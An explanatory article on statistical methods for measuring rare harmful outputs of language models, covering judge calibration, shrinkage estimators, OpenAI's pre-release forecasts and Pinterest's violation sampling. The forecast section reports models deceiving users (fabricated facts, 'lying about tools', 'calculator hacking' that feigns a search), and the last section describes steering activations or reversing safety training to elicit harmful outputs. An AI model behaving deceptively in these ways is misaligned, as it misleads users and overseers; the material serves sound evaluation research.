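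Judge scores can be more useful when each score is replaced with the harm rate among responses that received it. In an invented example, a judge gives 80% of responses a score of 0.1, 15% a score of 0.5 and 5% a score of 0.9. The harm rates in these three groups are 1%, 4% and 80%. The squared correlation between score and label is 0.36, and replacing the scores with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.80 raises it to 0.58. With a large judged pool, each human label is then worth 2.4 labels used without the judge, up from 1.6 with the original scores.

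A second method, AREPPI, is for categories where the judge may behave differently than it does in others. It fits one curve to the other categories and another to the category's own labels, then blends them in the proportion that best predicts the human labels. To avoid testing a curve on the labels used to fit it, the method splits the category's labels in two and uses each half to predict the other, which leaves very few labels for each fit.

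Emmenegger and colleagues applied both methods to 72 comparisons of how language models answered 186 election questions when the user mentioned a race or a political party. Each comparison had 40 labelled pairs of answers, and five people scored each pair for similarity in meaning. GPT-5-mini was the judge. GREPPI gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI, especially with few labels, and AREPPI's intervals became similarly narrow as the number of labels grew. The true averages for the unlabelled pairs are unknown, so this part of the study can't test whether the narrower intervals had the right coverage.

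For that, they treated GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GREPPI again had the smallest errors. But at small sample sizes, all the methods that tuned a slope gave intervals that were too narrow, because they used the same few labels to choose the slope and measure the remaining error. Fixing the slope at 1 improved coverage and hardly changed GREPPI's error, since the curve had already put the scores on the right scale. With raw yes-or-no verdicts and rare harm, a slope of 1 would be a poor choice, as the 40-label case showed. Estimating the slope from other categories' labels avoids both problems.

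### What helped on 34 task types

Kawano and colleagues developed prediction-powered smoothing, which uses the Fay–Herriot model to shrink each group's tuned PPI estimate toward the prediction of a regression on a group-level average, such as the judge's mean score. An extension called taxonomy smoothing also lets related groups share a deviation from the regression line. For example, if a benchmark's task types are all harder than the regression predicts, their estimates all move down.

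They tested this on the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 9,324 questions from 34 task types in five benchmarks. They drew a random 10% of the questions 100 times, about 27 per task type in each draw, and compared the estimates with the true accuracy, which they could calculate because they knew the answer to every question. In place of a judge, they used one of three sources of information about each question: whether an earlier model specialised in mathematics had answered it correctly, whether a small general model had, or the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had. The table shows how the typical error (root mean squared error) fell as they added each step.

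| Step | Maths specialist | Small general model | Share of earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Shrink towards a common mean | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Correct with tuned PPI first | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Shrink towards a prediction instead | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Add taxonomy smoothing | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

Pooling alone lowered the typical error by only 2%, probably because accuracy varies so much between task types that a common mean is a poor guess for any of them. How much pooling helps with harm rates depends on how much the rates vary between categories. In the eight invented categories, the weight of 0.75 would lower the typical error by about 13%.

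With the best source of information, the record of 2,200 earlier models on the same prompts, all the steps together cut the squared error by almost half. The resulting error of 0.059 was only slightly worse than the 0.056 from doubling the number of labelled questions and using none of the steps. But few safety evaluators have such an informative record. Using a single earlier model reduced the error from 0.082 to 0.070 or 0.072, which may be a more realistic guide to the gains they can expect.

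The two single models' answers correlated almost equally with phi-4's on individual questions (0.31 and 0.33), yet switching from a common mean to a prediction lowered the error about three times as much with the general model as with the specialist. The specialist did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its average scores on those task types were misleading predictors of phi-4's accuracy. Taxonomy smoothing recovered much of the loss because the specialist's errors were similar within each benchmark but differed between benchmarks.

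Two safety judges could differ in the same way. If both agree with people on 90% of responses, but one makes its mistakes evenly across categories and the other makes most of them in fraud, the first will provide much better shrinkage targets.

### Predicting averages better than single ratings

A judge can also be much better at predicting group averages than individual labels. Kawano and colleagues showed this with PRISM's 1-to-100 user ratings. They divided the 68,371 rated responses into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 models and 3 types of conversation, and had GPT-5-nano predict each rating from the conversation. Its predictions correlated at 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the group averages, because much of the unpredictable variation in individual ratings averages out over about a thousand responses per group.

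A judge with a correlation of 0.40 (a squared correlation of 0.16) is too poor to use for PPI by Arawjo's rule. With about 108 labels per group, tuned PPI indeed lowered the typical error only from 2.51 to 2.42 rating points. Using the judge's group averages as shrinkage targets lowered it to 2.25, and taxonomy smoothing lowered it to 1.94.

These gains are smaller than one might expect from a correlation of 0.93, because the sampling error was already fairly small with 108 labels per group. With 20 labels per group, the same predictions would probably have helped more.

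The lowest error, 1.53 points, came from adding facts about each response, including its length and whether the user had chosen it over the alternatives. Users rated the responses they chose at 81.7 on average and the others at 54.1, so the choice strongly predicts the rating. A safety evaluator has no equivalent signal for whether a response breaks a policy. Surprisingly, adding taxonomy smoothing to this model raised the error to 1.72 points.

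### Choosing an estimator from one sample

Taxonomy smoothing helped in one version of the PRISM analysis and hurt in another, so evaluators need a way to choose among methods without knowing the true rates. The usual way is cross-validation. Evaluators divide each category's labels into, say, five parts, compute the estimate from four, compare it with the direct estimate from the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The average squared difference is the naive score.

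This score is much too high when labels are few. If a category has 40 labels, each part has 8. At a harm rate of 7.5%, the direct estimate from 8 labels has a standard error of 9.3 points, so even a perfect estimator would appear wrong by 9.3 points.

Kawano and colleagues remove this noise in two steps. In each category, their score is

$$\text{naive score}-(A-2B)-(d-2C).$$

$A$ is the variance among the five held-out direct estimates, and $B$ is their covariance with the estimates computed from the other four parts. Subtracting $A-2B$ removes the error that comes from dividing the sample. Dong and Li proposed this correction earlier in 2026.

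The second bracket corrects for chance error in the whole sample. If the 40 labels happen to include too many harmful responses, the held-out parts will too, on average, and an estimator that reproduces the excess will look accurate. Here $d$ is the sampling variance of the direct estimate from all the labels, and $C$ is its covariance with the estimator under test. The direct estimate has $C=d$, so the correction raises its score by $d$. An estimator that ignores the labels has $C=0$, so the correction lowers its score by $d$. For a shrunken estimate that gives the direct estimate a weight of $w$, $C$ is about $wd$.

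They compared this score with three alternatives on seven candidate estimators for the PRISM data. Two of the alternatives split the same total number of labels between separate samples for fitting and testing. The results are averages over 100 repeated samples.

| Method of choosing | True error of the chosen estimator | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
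| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Separate samples, 50/50 | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Separate samples, 80/20 | 1.68 | 3.54 |

Choosing a method by the naive score worked just as well as choosing by the corrected one, so evaluators who only want to pick a method could use either. The correction matters when they want to report how accurate the chosen estimates are, but even the corrected score can be misleading in a single sample. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues work through in detail, the corrected score ranked all seven candidates in the right order but put the winner's error at 1.09 points, when its true typical error was 1.53.

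### From accuracy and satisfaction to harm

These studies measured correct answers, user ratings, the meaning of election answers, and galaxies, not harm rates. The closest case that Kawano and colleagues mention is a Pinterest system that Dobi and others described in 2026. It uses a daily random sample to estimate how common policy-violating content is in each area of the site, but it uses direct estimates and handles rare violations by taking larger samples and pooling weeks of data.

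The Fay–Herriot model can't shrink a group whose labels all agree, because the estimated sampling variance is zero. This hardly arose in these studies, but it becomes a problem when harm is rare. Kawano and colleagues excluded such task types from their error figures, but these made up only 0.6 of the 34 on average. If categories had a harm rate of 5% and samples of 27 responses, about a quarter of them would have no harmful responses in their sample and would drop out.

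The cross-validation score fails in these categories too. Every held-out part gives a harm rate of 0%, $A$ and $d$ are both zero, and the direct estimate of 0% gets a perfect score. A shrunken estimate of 2% scores worse, although it's probably closer to the true rate.

The beta-binomial model offers a way around this, because it works with counts. Instead of a common mean $m$, each category gets its own mean $m_i$, predicted from its flag rate. If the prediction is 4% and the remaining spread is 3 points, the prior has the weight of about 42 responses. A category with no harmful responses out of 40 then gets an estimate of

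$$\frac{0+0.04\times42}{40+42}\approx2.0\%.$$

This version leaves out the PPI correction, which made little difference in the 40-label case once the judge supplied the target. It has not been tested on harm data, but it uses the judge to supply the target, where the judge was most useful, and gives a sensible estimate when the count is zero.

### A wrong target where labels are fewest

Shrinkage moves an estimate furthest when a category has few labels, which is also when a bad target is hardest to correct from the labels. In the PRISM data, smoothing narrowed the intervals from about 15 points to 7 for the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates. Those groups also had the lowest satisfaction, so Kawano and colleagues see an advantage in gaining precision where monitoring may matter most, but this holds only if the predictions for those groups are good. Overall coverage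 was close to 95%, but that measure weights each group by its traffic, so failures in small groups would barely affect it.

In an invented example, a self-harm category has a true harm rate of 12%. The judge misses most self-harm, so the regression on flag rates predicts 2%, and PPI adds almost nothing to the human labels. The regression predicts the other categories well, and the evaluators use the remaining spread of 3 points for every category, including self-harm. The table gives the average estimate over repeated samples, with the sampling variance treated as known.

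| Human labels in the category | Weight on its own labels | Shrunk to the judge-based prediction (2%) | Shrunk to a common mean (7.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 2.8% | 8.9% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 11.6% |

The judge-based target, which was much better on average, is far worse in this category. With 40 labels, a typical 95% interval would end at 9.6%, well below the true rate. If the company retrains its model whenever a harm rate exceeds 10%, it would probably not retrain it for this category.

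Evaluators can check for this by comparing each category's own estimate with its prediction. A check that flags gaps of more than 1.96 standard errors, allowing for the 3-point spread, would catch this failure only about one time in ten with 10 labels, about a third of the time with 40, and almost nine times in ten with 200. Cross-validation won't reliably reveal the problem, because it averages the error over all categories, and the judge-based target does reduce that average.

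Taxonomy smoothing helps if the judge fails across a whole branch of related categories, as the maths specialist did with instruction-following, because the labelled samples from those categories together show that the predictions are too low. It doesn't help when the judge fails in one category but predicts accurately in the related ones. The accurate predictions may even lead the method to rely more on the wrong one.

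Evaluators therefore need to use what they know about the judge before they fit any model. If the judge's written policy doesn't mention self-harm, they can leave that category out of the judge-based regression, shrink it towards a common mean or not at all, and give it more human labels than the others. The usual temptation is to give it fewer, because a low flag rate makes a category look like a poor use of reviewers' time.

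## Harms that occur a few times in 100,000 responses

Most of the examples so far used harm rates between 1% and 25%, far above those in ordinary use. In ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report 3.7 self-harm responses per 100,000 and 4.6 extremist ones. At 3.7 per 100,000, a random sample of 4,000 responses would contain no self-harm responses 86% of the time.

When harm is this rare, the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of cases found rather than the number of responses checked. A count of $k$ cases has a standard error of about $\sqrt k$, so its relative error is about $1/\sqrt k$. Measuring a rate to within about 10% therefore takes 100 cases. If the rate is 3.7 per 100,000, finding that many takes about 2.7 million responses.

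Ratios also become more useful than differences. If a rate rises from 4 to 40 per 100,000, the increase is only 0.036 percentage points, but ten times as many users receive a harmful response. Ratios of small counts are very noisy, however. If the two counts are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/k_1+1/k_2}$. If evaluators find 4 harmful responses from an old model and 8 in an equally large sample from a new one, the estimated ratio is 2, but its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 6.6.

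### Flags when there is no harm

A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000 has a specificity of 99.99%, far better than any judge in the earlier examples. It would still flag 10 in every 100,000 responses if none were harmful. These false alarms hardly matter in a red-team test but can far outnumber the real cases in ordinary traffic. The figures in the table are based on a judge that also catches 80% of harmful responses.

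| True cases per 100,000 | Flags per 100,000 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 7% |
| 10 | 18 | 44% |
| 100 | 90 | 89% |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for Pinterest, an image-sharing site. False alarms raise the measured rate by a proportion of roughly the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate, which grows without limit as harm gets rarer. Misses lower it only by the share of harm that the judge misses. The measured rate is therefore usually too high for rare harms.

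The floor of false flags also makes changes in the true rate harder to see. Suppose a judge catches all harm but also wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 responses. If the true rate triples from 2 to 6 per 100,000, the flag rate rises only from 12 to 16.

Evaluators can't easily measure the floor by labelling random harmless responses. By the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of labels, evaluators who found no false alarms in about 30,000 labels could conclude only that the judge wrongly flags fewer than 10 per 100,000. That limit is nearly three times the reported self-harm rate. Lowering it to 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 labels with no false alarms.

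A low flag rate limits the number of false alarms, because every false alarm is also a flag. If a judge flags 3.7 responses per 100,000, its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. But we can't tell from the flag rate alone whether all of those flags are real or none are.

People can check the flagged responses by reading them all, since a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000 is only about 26 responses. Labelling by verdict therefore takes little work for flagged responses, but it is almost impossible for unflagged ones. To show that missed harm adds at most 1 case per 100,000, people would have to label about 300,000 unflagged responses and find no harm in any of them. Evaluators may have to publish the rate of confirmed cases and describe it as a lower bound.

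### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams and colleagues tried to predict such low rates before a model's release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. Automated judges then checked each new response against 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or self-harm advice, and the other nine mostly covered dishonest behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. They used the share of responses flagged in each category as the forecast of the new model's rate after release.

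After release, they ran the same judges on real traffic and compared the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
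| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team finalized these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release because they had improved their method, but they did so before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in hindsight.

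Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation on a log scale was 0.91. Much of this comes from the large differences between categories, because any forecast that predicts a far higher rate of fabricated facts than of extremism will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the log-scale correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are reused as the forecast.

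The team had planned a test of the new method against that simple alternative. The test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the later count, then averaged the scores over the categories. The new method did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66).

This kind of score gives the most weight to common categories. The forecast for "conceals uncertainty" was 339.0 per 100,000, 1.4 times the observed 246.8. That error counted over five times as much as the error for extremism, where the forecast was 3.5 times too low. Without the fabricated facts category, the new method would have come out ahead on average. The team had first copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and with that mistake in the baseline, the new method did come out ahead on average, though not significantly (p = 0.20).

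The forecasts were more useful when rates changed. In 11 categories, the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the forecast was closer than the old rate to the new one in 8 of them. Over three releases, rates for disallowed content changed by at least that much 13 times. The forecasts got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 for tests on challenging prompts.

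The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The old rate of 11.0 would have been much closer. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their test environment and the real product. They estimate that the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the environments had matched.

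### Agreement doesn't validate the judges

The same judges, based on GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecasts and the observed rates. If a judge wrongly flagged 10 of every 100,000 responses and there were no real harm, the forecast and the observed rate would both be about 10 per 100,000, and the forecast would look accurate. It would also look accurate if the judge missed 90% of the harm in both samples.

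Williams and colleagues write that OpenAI had validated these judges for earlier safety reports, but their paper gives no sensitivity or specificity for any category. Readers therefore can't correct the rates or work out how many flags were real. They also can't tell whether violence, which the judges flagged more than three times as often as self-harm, was really that much more common.

The study provides evidence about whether old conversations can predict what the judges will flag in new traffic. OpenAI would need to publish human labels for the flagged responses to show how much harm the flags represent. The rates for the eleven kinds of disallowed content imply about 2,200 flags in 700,000 responses, and a small team could read the flagged responses.

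### Estimating a rate from zero cases

A forecast of exactly zero causes trouble when evaluators compare ratios, because any later case makes the forecast infinitely wrong. OpenAI's team avoided this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces $k/n$ with

$$\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

This is the Bayesian estimate under a beta prior with the weight of a single response. With no cases in 50,000 responses, the estimate is 0.5/50,001, or 1.0 per 100,000. It depends only on the category's own data, so it would be the same whether the other categories had rates near zero or in the hundreds per 100,000.

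Gamma-Poisson shrinkage uses the other categories too. It is the version of beta-binomial shrinkage for rare events. The count follows a Poisson distribution with mean $n\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the category's true rate, and the true rates follow a gamma distribution with shape $a$ and mean $m$. The estimate is

$$\frac{k+a}{n+b},\qquad b=\frac{a}{m}.$$

If an invented prior has a shape of 0.8 and a mean of 20 per 100,000, then $b$ is $0.8/0.0002$, or 4,000 responses. Zero cases in 50,000 responses now gives an estimated rate of $0.8/54{,}000$, or about 1.5 per 100,000.

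Here the two methods differ mainly because one adds 0.5 cases and the other adds 0.8. The difference is clearer in smaller samples with several cases. The table gives rates per 100,000.

| Cases and responses | Direct estimate | Jeffreys | Gamma-Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 50,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 30 in 50,000 | 60 | 61 | 57 |
| 0 in 5,000 | 0 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 3 in 5,000 | 60 | 70 | 42 |

Jeffreys smoothing raises every low rate, because its prior has a mean of 50%. It prevents estimates of zero but doesn't correct the estimates for categories that look bad by chance. Gamma-Poisson shrinkage lowers those estimates, but it can also underestimate the rate for a category that really is bad.

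The invented prior is fairly realistic. Matching moments across the eleven kinds of disallowed content in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 traffic gives a mean of 28 per 100,000 and a shape of about 0.75. With 700,000 responses, a prior equivalent to a few thousand responses hardly changes an estimate unless the count is zero or close to it, so OpenAI lost little by using the simpler method. Shrinkage would matter more if evaluators divided the same traffic by country, language or week.

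Neither method can supply information that the data lack. On OpenAI's challenging prompts, none of the three earlier models produced any extremist responses. Smoothing let the team include those zeros in a log-scale regression, but the regression predicted a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 4.6.

### Over a million pairs of drugs and side effects

Drug regulators have used gamma-Poisson shrinkage for decades. They receive reports of suspected side effects from patients and doctors, and they look for drugs and side effects that are reported together unusually often. DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) applied the method to 1,398 drugs and 952 kinds of side effect. The table had about 1.3 million cells with a total count of 4.9 million, and most cells contained 0 or 1.

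The regulator first calculates the count expected if drugs and side effects were unrelated. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of a drug with 800 recorded diagnoses. If seizures make up 1% of the diagnoses for all drugs, the expected number for this drug is 8. The regulator then compares the observed count with the expected one.

The ratio can be enormous when the expected count is tiny. A single report with an expected count of 0.0001 gives a ratio of 10,000. DuMouchel's model treats the true ratios as draws from a mixture of two gamma distributions. As *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) explains, one suits the many pairs with a ratio near 1, and the other suits the few with a real association. Given an observed count $n$ and an expected count $E$, a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$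 leads to an estimated ratio of

$$\frac{n+\alpha}{E+\beta}.$$

The mixture averages two such estimates, as in the earlier example with category H. With invented values of $\alpha=\beta=2$, the ratio of 10,000 falls to 3/2.0001, or about 1.5, because $\beta$ keeps the denominator from approaching zero.

The US drug regulator, the FDA, uses an extended version in its routine monitoring. In its data, a ratio of 10,000 based on one report shrinks to a score close to 1, while a much lower ratio can stand out if it is based on more reports. When the evidence is strong, the score stays high after shrinkage. In an example from *pvEBayes* (2025), which describes software for a related model, 12 reports linked the cholesterol drug lovastatin to a muscle disorder, when only 0.02 were expected. Shrinkage lowered the ratio from 600 to about 25.

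These scores aren't rates of harm, because nobody knows how many side effects go unreported. A high score can't establish on its own that the drug caused the problem, so the FDA treats it as a reason to investigate.

Shrinking a ratio may still be useful for harm rates, with the expected count taken from the previous model. Suppose the previous model's rate in a category was 4 per 100,000, so evaluators expect 2 cases in 50,000 responses. If they find 8, the direct ratio is 4. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ again, the shrunken ratio is 10/4, or 2.5, and the estimated rate is 10 per 100,000 instead of 16. If they find none, the shrunken ratio is 0.5 and the estimated rate is 2 per 100,000.

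This approach would suit data like OpenAI's, where GPT-5.4's rate was within a factor of two of GPT-5.2's in 13 of 20 categories. It would fail for new kinds of misbehaviour, such as calculator hacking when it first appeared with GPT-5.1, because the expected count would be zero and no ratio could be calculated. The suggestion is also based on another field and has not been tested on harm rates.

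Another advantage of the drug data is that more than a million cells determine the prior very precisely. With only twenty harm categories, the prior would be much less certain, as it was with eight. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) is critical of empirical Bayes in general but describes DuMouchel's work as a model of how to share information between groups.

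### How Pinterest measures violations every day

Pinterest can't rely on user complaints, because many users don't report harmful posts. Dobi and colleagues instead estimate the share of all views that went to content violating a policy. In a uniform random sample, most labels would go to harmless posts that few people saw. So each day, their system is more likely to sample posts with more views or higher risk scores from an existing safety model.

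The estimate then reverses this preference. If post $i$ has $C_i$ views, a label $Y_i$ of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and a probability $\pi_i$ of being drawn each time, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i C_i/\pi_i}.$$

In Pinterest's standard design, a post's selection probability $\pi_i$ is nearly proportional to its views times its risk score, so the views cancel and each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its score. A post with a score of 0.01 counts 80 times as much as one with a score of 0.8. Poor risk scores widen the interval but don't bias the estimate in large samples, as long as every post has some chance of selection.

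Across three policy areas, this design found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation with a violation rate of about 0.5%, sampling by views and score made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, which would need about 3.4 times as many labels to match it. Raising the scores to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few low-scoring posts then had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

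A language model labels the sampled posts using a written policy that experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest publishes a new measure, the model's labels must agree closely enough with the majority label from three people. After that, people keep checking a random part of the daily sample, and the team retests the model on fresh sets of expert labels. Because the daily checks use the same sampling design, evaluators can weight them to estimate the model's errors on what users saw.

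Judges differed widely on the expert-labelled sets. In one policy area, sensitivity ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's (Claude Opus 4.6) to 4 points above it (Gemini 3.1 Pro). A majority vote of three language models had sensitivity 5 points below the reviewer's, but its false-alarm rate was 2.7 points lower. Those sets presumably contain many borderline posts. On ordinary content, a 2.7-point difference would mean 2,700 extra false flags per 100,000, so such sets can't measure the false-alarm floor.

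By default, Pinterest publishes the rate without correcting for the judge's errors. The team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. This rule is sensible but hard to check for rare violations. If the measured rate is 100 per 100,000, the limit is 1 false alarm in 10,000, which again takes about 30,000 labels to confirm. If the measured rate is 10 per 100,000, it takes about 300,000.

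An uncorrected rate can still reveal changes if the judge's errors stay constant. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. When the rate jumps, the team labels the same posts again and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting the increase as real. Pinterest doesn't disclose its violation rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the floor matters there.

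### Making rare failures common

If a failure occurs once in 10 million responses, even a sample of a million will miss it about 90% of the time. Evaluators can sometimes measure such failures by deliberately making them more common and then correcting the estimate for that change.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this for one prompt at a time. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, collect responses from this unsafe version, and weight each by how probable it is under the original model compared with the unsafe one. For $k$ responses $x_j$, the estimate is

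$$\frac1k\sum_j \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_j)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_j)}\,h(x_j),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the unsafe version gives 50 harmful responses out of 500, each 1,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimate is $50\times0.001/500$, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no cases in 500 responses. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

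Testing only one response per prompt can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, an automated judge marked 1.6% of the responses harmful. When the model gave 10,000 responses to each request, the judge found at least one harmful response for 74.0% of the requests.

The false-alarm floor matters here too, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one response to only 17.9% of the requests, so its false-alarm rate was probably much lower than 1 in 10,000, at least for that model. The 74.0% would still be more convincing if people had confirmed the flagged responses.

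The weighted estimate still has this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's responses, including false alarms. But it makes human checking practical, since people could read the 50 flagged responses from the unsafe version. They would still need to look for harm the judge missed in the unflagged responses.

These methods measure the risk of one prompt, while a category's harm rate is an average over many prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude. To estimate the category's rate, evaluators would have to draw a random sample of prompts from the population, estimate the risk of each, and average the results. If a few rare prompts cause most of the harm, the sample may miss them.

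The methods also require access to the model's output probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) needs two versions of the model, from before and after safety training. It reverses and exaggerates the effect of that training until failures become common, then extrapolates back to the trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled responses, it estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling. The paper's main example is a coding error that a simple program can recognise, which avoids most of the problems with judges, but few harm categories have such a clear test.
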